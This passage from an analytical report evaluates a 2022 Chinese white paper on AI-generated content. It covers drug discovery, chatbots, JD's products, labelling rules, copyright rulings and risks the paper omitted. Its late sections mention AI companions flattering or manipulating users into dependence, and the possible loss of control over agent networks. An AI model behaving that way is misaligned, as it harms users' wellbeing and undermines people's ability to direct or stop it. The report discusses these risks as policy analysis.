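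Approvals are the strictest test. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 50 new drugs in 2024, and 30% of that would be 15. By the end of 2025, it had approved no drug designed by generative AI. The test is somewhat unfair because a drug often takes ten years to get from discovery to approval, so a molecule discovered in 2023 could not normally have reached patients by 2025.

Clinical trials are a fairer measure, but the result is similar. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 67 AI-discovered molecules in trials in 2023. These were a small share of the thousands of drugs in trials worldwide, and some were found with methods older than generative AI. Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a lung-scarring disease, is one of the most advanced drugs designed by generative AI. It gave encouraging results in a mid-stage trial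 in 2025, but the trial had only 71 patients, too few to establish whether the drug works. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib had reached late-stage trials, but its designers relied mainly on physics-based simulation.

Materials are harder to count. In 2023 Google DeepMind published about 380,000 predicted crystal structures likely to be stable, several times the number known before. If predictions count as discoveries, AI's share passed 30% with that release. But other laboratories had independently made only 736 of the structures, and DeepMind's system mostly screened candidates instead of generating them in the usual sense.

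The drug forecast is *not borne out*, and the materials forecast is *untestable* without an agreed meaning of "discovered". The institutes share the blame for the drug forecast because they repeated a figure that allowed only about four years, when drug projects often take ten.

### Programming and the general assistant

The white paper's largest gaps are programming and the general-purpose assistant. GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, went on general sale in June 2022 for $10 a month. The institutes were still updating their text that month, yet the applications chapter has no section on software. The closest use it describes is automating repetitive work in engineering design.

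The white paper also has no section on an assistant that can answer almost any question. It does describe people talking to machines, but the machine usually has a face and one job, such as serving bank customers or keeping a patient company.

The AIGC White Paper's definition of content may explain the gaps on both code and chatbots. It presents AIGC as the successor to professionally generated content (PGC) and user-generated content (UGC), which people make for an audience. Programs, which run on a computer, and chatbot answers, which usually have only one reader, don't fit easily into that history of films, articles and posts.

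This left out much of what people later used chatbots for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified messages from the chatbot's consumer users. Nearly 80% of conversations were for practical advice, information or writing. About a tenth of messages were requests for teaching or tutoring, which the institutes had expected synthetic teachers to provide on video. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages, partly because many programmers use specialised tools. On Anthropic's Claude, which is popular with programmers, computing and mathematical tasks made up about 36% of conversations in 2025.

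Chinese users have similar habits. The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the country's official internet surveys, counted 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024. Of these, 77.6% used it to answer questions and 45.5% as an office assistant. By June 2025 the number of users had roughly doubled, to 515 million.

### Did JD's business shape the choice?

JD probably had more influence on the applications chapter's detailed treatment of digital hosts and 3D products than on the order of industries. It had an obvious reason to favour retail, and e-commerce is one of the four leading industries. But the white paper gives e-commerce about three pages, roughly as many as film, and the applications chapter never names JD. The main retail examples come from other companies, including JD's rival Alibaba, and CAICT drew the map of applications.

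JD's later products suggest that the institutes chose the right industry but misjudged which tools would matter most. Their e-commerce section covers 3D models, virtual hosts and virtual shops, but doesn't mention ordinary product pictures or sales copy. In 2023 JD introduced a tool that turned one product photograph into a full set of marketing images, and claimed that it cut costs by 90% and production time from seven days to half a day. According to *Empowering Joyful Shopping*, a company review of 2024, more than 350,000 merchants used the tool's successor more than 10 million times a day. That is over three times as many merchants as JD reported for its digital hosts two years later. The tool was free, which helps explain its popularity.

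JD also built the kind of assistant that the white paper had left out. Its shopping chatbot, Jingyan, had more than 50 million users, according to the 2024 review. By Singles' Day 2026, customers could video-call a digital human in JD's AI app, chat with it, and order nappies by asking for them. JD reported that daily use of the app peaked at more than five times its normal level during the festival, but didn't give the number of users.

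JD helped write the forecast about digital humans and then spent years trying to fulfil it with these products, on a platform where it could promote its own hosts. If JD's counts are accurate, the growth in merchants is still evidence of demand, but it is weaker evidence of foresight than the same growth would be at a company that had no part in the white paper.

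## Which governance problems did it foresee, and what did China do about them?

CAICT and JD Explore Academy spent about five pages on the problems of AIGC and another five on advice for dealing with them. They were right that labelling and copyright were unresolved, although a draft regulation already contained much of their advice on labelling. They said very little about the risks of the chatbots that arrived soon afterwards.

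### Technology, companies and rules

The institutes' technical worries were opacity, fragility and bias. Developers cannot easily see why a neural network gave a particular result, which makes its mistakes hard to correct. A system that does well in tests may fail when its input contains a little random noise, especially if it was trained on few examples. A system trained on biased data may reproduce the bias for years.

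Their second group of problems concerned companies. Most companies checked content first with software and then with people. The software raised many false alarms, partly because people who posted banned material kept changing its form. Many companies contracted out the human checks, for which the industry had no common standard. The institutes also thought that small newcomers were releasing tools they could not manage, which helped plagiarists and people spreading fakes.

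The third group was about rules. National plans promised support for digital culture, but local governments still had to turn that support into practical measures. Copyright in generated work was unclear. Convincing fakes were hard to police because people tend to believe what they see, and because their makers are anonymous, numerous and scattered.

The outlook is oddly more relaxed, with the institutes predicting that independent AI creation would fill the "supervision gaps" left by professional and user-generated content, without explaining how. That forecast is *not borne out*. Generated content created so much new work for regulators that China introduced four sets of rules for it between 2023 and 2026.

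### Advice that was partly in a draft

The AIGC White Paper has advice for government, industry, companies and the public, and in each case the advice on growth comes before the advice on risk. The main proposals on risk were:

- The government should clarify who is liable for harm, taking into account both the user's intent and the effect.
- Those who make generated content should label it, and the media that spread it should get better at recognising it.
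- Regulators should consider guidelines that sort AIGC into classes and grades.
- Industry bodies should write standards, settle disputes and keep blacklists.
- The public should learn to recognise fakes, with the help of free checking tools and advice lines.

Some of this advice was already in official documents. The institutes cite the draft rules on deep synthesis that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published in January 2022. DigiChina published an English version, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). The draft required labels, required companies to correct false rumours, and encouraged industry self-regulation. Graded supervision had also appeared in the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, which the institutes cite too.

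The draft was ahead of the white paper in listing "question-and-answer dialogues" among the technologies it covered. The white paper came out seven months later and had no section on chatbots.

### How labelling became law

| Rules | In force | What they did about labels | Could the institutes have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | Required hidden marks, and visible labels where people might be misled | Yes, mostly from the draft |
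| Generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Applied the existing labelling duty to these services | No, but little was new |
| Labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Added checks by platforms and declarations by users | No, but they had suggested a duty for media |
| Human-like services | 15 July 2026 | Added reminders that the user is talking to AI | No |
| Digital humans | Still a draft in August 2026 | Would require labels on digital humans | No |

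The Cyberspace Administration and two ministries issued the final deep synthesis rules, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft had required visible labels on whole classes of content. The final version requires them only where the public might be confused or misled. It also dropped an order to stop transmitting unlabelled content and added a ban on removing labels.

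The interim measures on generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), require providers to label pictures, videos and other output under the deep synthesis rules. They also adopt graded supervision as a principle and leave the details to later rules.

The 2025 measures turned a general duty into a procedure. In the English text, AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), it works roughly as follows:

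1. The service that generates a picture adds a visible notice where the rules require one. It also writes hidden data into the file, including the provider's name or code and a reference number.
2. A user who posts the picture must declare that AI made it.
3. The platform looks for the hidden data. If the data confirm that the picture is AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
4. If the platform finds no such data but the user has declared the picture, the label warns that it *may* be generated. If there is no declaration either, but the platform detects traces of AI, the label calls it *suspected* generated content.

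The procedure has a weak point because a user may ask for a file without the visible notice, as long as the provider explains the user's duties and keeps a record for at least six months. Someone who then strips out the hidden data and declares nothing breaks the rules, but the platform can rely only on its detection software to identify the file.

The institutes' best claim to foresight on labelling concerns the platform checks. The draft placed its duties mainly on the services that make content, but the institutes also wanted clear requirements for the media that spread it. China introduced such requirements two and a half years later.

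There is no evidence that the white paper led to these rules. The labelling measures cite only laws and earlier regulations as their basis. CAICT's parent ministry co-signed the final deep synthesis rules, so CAICT may have known what officials were planning, and some of its advice may have reported their thinking.

#### Digital humans

The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on digital humans on 3 April 2026. Their stated aims are healthy development and the protection of public interests (Li, 2026, *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*). Huang Chunlin, a lawyer who advises retailers, says the requirements include labelling, registration and safety assessment. The rules would therefore affect the digital sales hosts that the institutes had recommended and that JD now supplies.

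The draft also comes closest to providing the clearer liability rules that the institutes wanted. As the law professor Chen Bing explained in the business newspaper Yicai in August 2026, it divides responsibility among technical suppliers, service providers, users and platforms. It holds whoever actually controls a digital human ultimately responsible for it, and it prohibits modelling one on a real person's face or voice without consent. Chen was still urging the government to put the rules into effect.

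### Copyright in generated work

Chinese copyright law protects "works", and the institutes reasoned that only a person can author one. They cited two court decisions that seemed to conflict.

In 2019 the Beijing Internet Court decided a law firm's case against Baidu over an article about legal data. The court held that a report generated automatically by database software was not a work, because no person had created it, but the court protected the firm's own article. In the other case, Tencent sued a financial website for copying a stock-market report written by Tencent's program Dreamwriter. The court in Shenzhen's Nanshan district protected the report because Tencent's staff had chosen the data, the template and the conditions that triggered the writing. The white paper dates this case to 2020, when it became widely known, but the judgment is from December 2019.

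Both courts looked for creative choices by people. The first found too few in the automatic report, and the second found enough in Dreamwriter's. The decisions are therefore easier to reconcile than the institutes suggested when they described the second as a reversal of the first.

#### The test for human input

The Beijing Internet Court applied similar reasoning to an image generator in November 2023. A man surnamed Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, and a blogger used it without permission. The court asked two main questions:

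- **Is the picture an intellectual achievement of a person?** Li had chosen and arranged the written instructions, set the technical parameters and selected the result.
- **Is it original?** Li had revised the instructions and settings after seeing the early versions, and the court thought these changes expressed his own taste and judgment.

The court treated the software as a tool, recognised Li as the author and awarded him 500 yuan. It limited its reasoning to the facts of the case, so a picture made with one short instruction might not qualify for copyright.

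Later courts applied much the same test but reached different results. In Changshu, a court protected a Midjourney picture of a heart-shaped balloon because its maker had repeatedly revised the instructions and edited the image. In Zhangjiagang, a designer lost a case over pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because she couldn't reproduce the pictures or show a record of how she had refined them. A higher court upheld the decision. In a case publicised in 2025, the Beijing Internet Court likewise rejected a claim from someone who had no original record of the creative process.

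The institutes were right that ownership would remain unclear. Courts now have a workable test, but the result in each case depends on how much the person can prove they did.

#### Using other people's work to train a model

The institutes addressed this question in half a sentence, asking for balanced protection of generated works and the data used to produce them. They also feared that mass imitation by AI would make existing artists' work less distinctive.

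The 2023 interim measures require providers to train on data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property rights, but they leave open whether copying a work to train a model is an infringement.

Two court cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, dealt with copyright in generative AI. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that a company had infringed copyright when its service generated pictures of the character. The court treated the company's failure to label AI-generated pictures as one sign of carelessness, but it refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model itself. A Hangzhou court held a platform liable for helping users infringe copyright by uploading Ultraman pictures and sharing small add-on models trained on them. It favoured a fairly lenient approach to training and a stricter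 one to what a model produces.

Four illustrators challenged AI training more directly by suing the company behind Xiaohongshu, a social media app, for training an image generator on their pictures. The Beijing Internet Court heard the case in June 2024. Neither the interim measures nor the Ultraman rulings set a general rule on whether such training infringes copyright.

### Risks the institutes left out

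The white paper usually attributes harm to a dishonest user, a careless company or a technical fault. It hardly discusses the harm that a system might do to an honest user while working much as designed. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had already described several such risks, including false information, misplaced trust in human-like chatbots and the loss of jobs, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (December 2021).

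#### Confident false answers

The institutes treated false information as something people make on purpose. But a language model produces likely sequences of words, which can be untrue, so a user with no bad intentions may receive a fluent, confident and wrong answer. OpenAI warned about this when it released ChatGPT.

Chinese regulators moved quickly to address inaccurate AI-generated content but had to soften their first proposal. In April 2023 they proposed that generated content should be true and accurate. The final measures only require providers to take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable, which companies could realistically do.

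#### Jobs

The institutes expected automation to free journalists for investigations and feature writing. They praised digital hosts for working through the night and restoration software for halving costs. They never discussed what would happen to presenters, editors or illustrators whose work was no longer needed, which is surprising because their economic case for AIGC rests on replacing scarce human labour.

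#### Emotional dependence

The white paper mentions people losing themselves in digital content and proposes graded guidelines as a remedy. It attributes the problem to the quantity of content. It discusses AI companionship only as a benefit, in a passage on psychiatric patients.

By 2026, Chinese regulation addressed dependence on AI companions. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which more than a fifth said they wanted to talk only to AI and not to other people. These answers are weak evidence of dependence, but they help explain the concern.

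The rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 apply to services offering sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, study tools and work assistants that do not offer it. According to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or control users psychologically. They must tell users that they are talking to AI, and remind them if they show signs of dependence. Xinhua adds that providers must give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and step in when someone is in extreme distress. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes extra protection for minors and elderly users.

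Several large Chinese AI services, including Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced that they were suspending their agent features around the time the rules took effect. Xinhua doesn't give their reasons.

Guo Qian of the Economic Information Daily reports that the rules encourage AI companionship in child care, elderly care and support for people with special needs. They also ban excessive flattery that harms users' real relationships. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) see manipulation by human-like systems as the common theme of several Chinese rules from that spring. The institutes had wanted digital humans with their own personalities, but did not consider that a personality might help a machine manipulate users.

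#### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

The institutes welcomed generative AI as a way to find new molecules, and cited research on designing proteins. They didn't mention that the same methods could help design weapons. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, published by Fabio Urbina and colleagues in March 2022, had shown this danger. The researchers changed a drug-discovery program to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be even more toxic. The team made none of them, so the experiment showed that design had become easy but did not test how hard production would be.

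The AIGC White Paper also barely discusses loss of control over AI. The institutes saw multimodal models as a step towards general AI and imagined large networks of agents working together. They listed "safety" and "stability" among the research topics for such networks, but did not discuss whether people could still direct or stop the agents.

### Was this outside the subject?

The two institutes had been more cautious a year earlier. CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which JD Explore Academy co-wrote, advised a cautious approach to research on general AI, according to its English translators' summary. The AIGC paper has no such advice, though its worries about fragility, opacity and bias closely match the 2021 paper's central concerns of stability, explainability and fairness.

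The institutes may have limited the 2022 paper to content because they had dealt with the wider risks elsewhere. The 2021 paper, which MacroPolo (2021) called China's first high-profile white paper on trustworthy AI, was prominent enough for them to assume that readers knew it. Before that, CAICT had written about threats to cyberspace, society and national security, as DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* shows. In April 2022, CAICT named trustworthiness and safety as one of three directions for AI, along with innovation and engineering.

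CAICT continued this work after 2022. In December 2024, an industry alliance that it helps to run published safety commitments in which 17 Chinese AI companies promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour. CAICT is also part of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) consider the association's creation a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. CAICT also wrote a long report on the subject, part of which the newsletter ChinAI translated into English as *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

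The explanation is reasonable for weapons and loss of control, which few readers would look for in a survey of digital content, but even there it is incomplete, because the institutes included general AI and drug discovery in their forecasts. It explains the other omissions poorly. A false answer is a fault in the content itself, the lost jobs would be in the industries the white paper covers, and the institutes themselves recommended AI companions for psychiatric patients.
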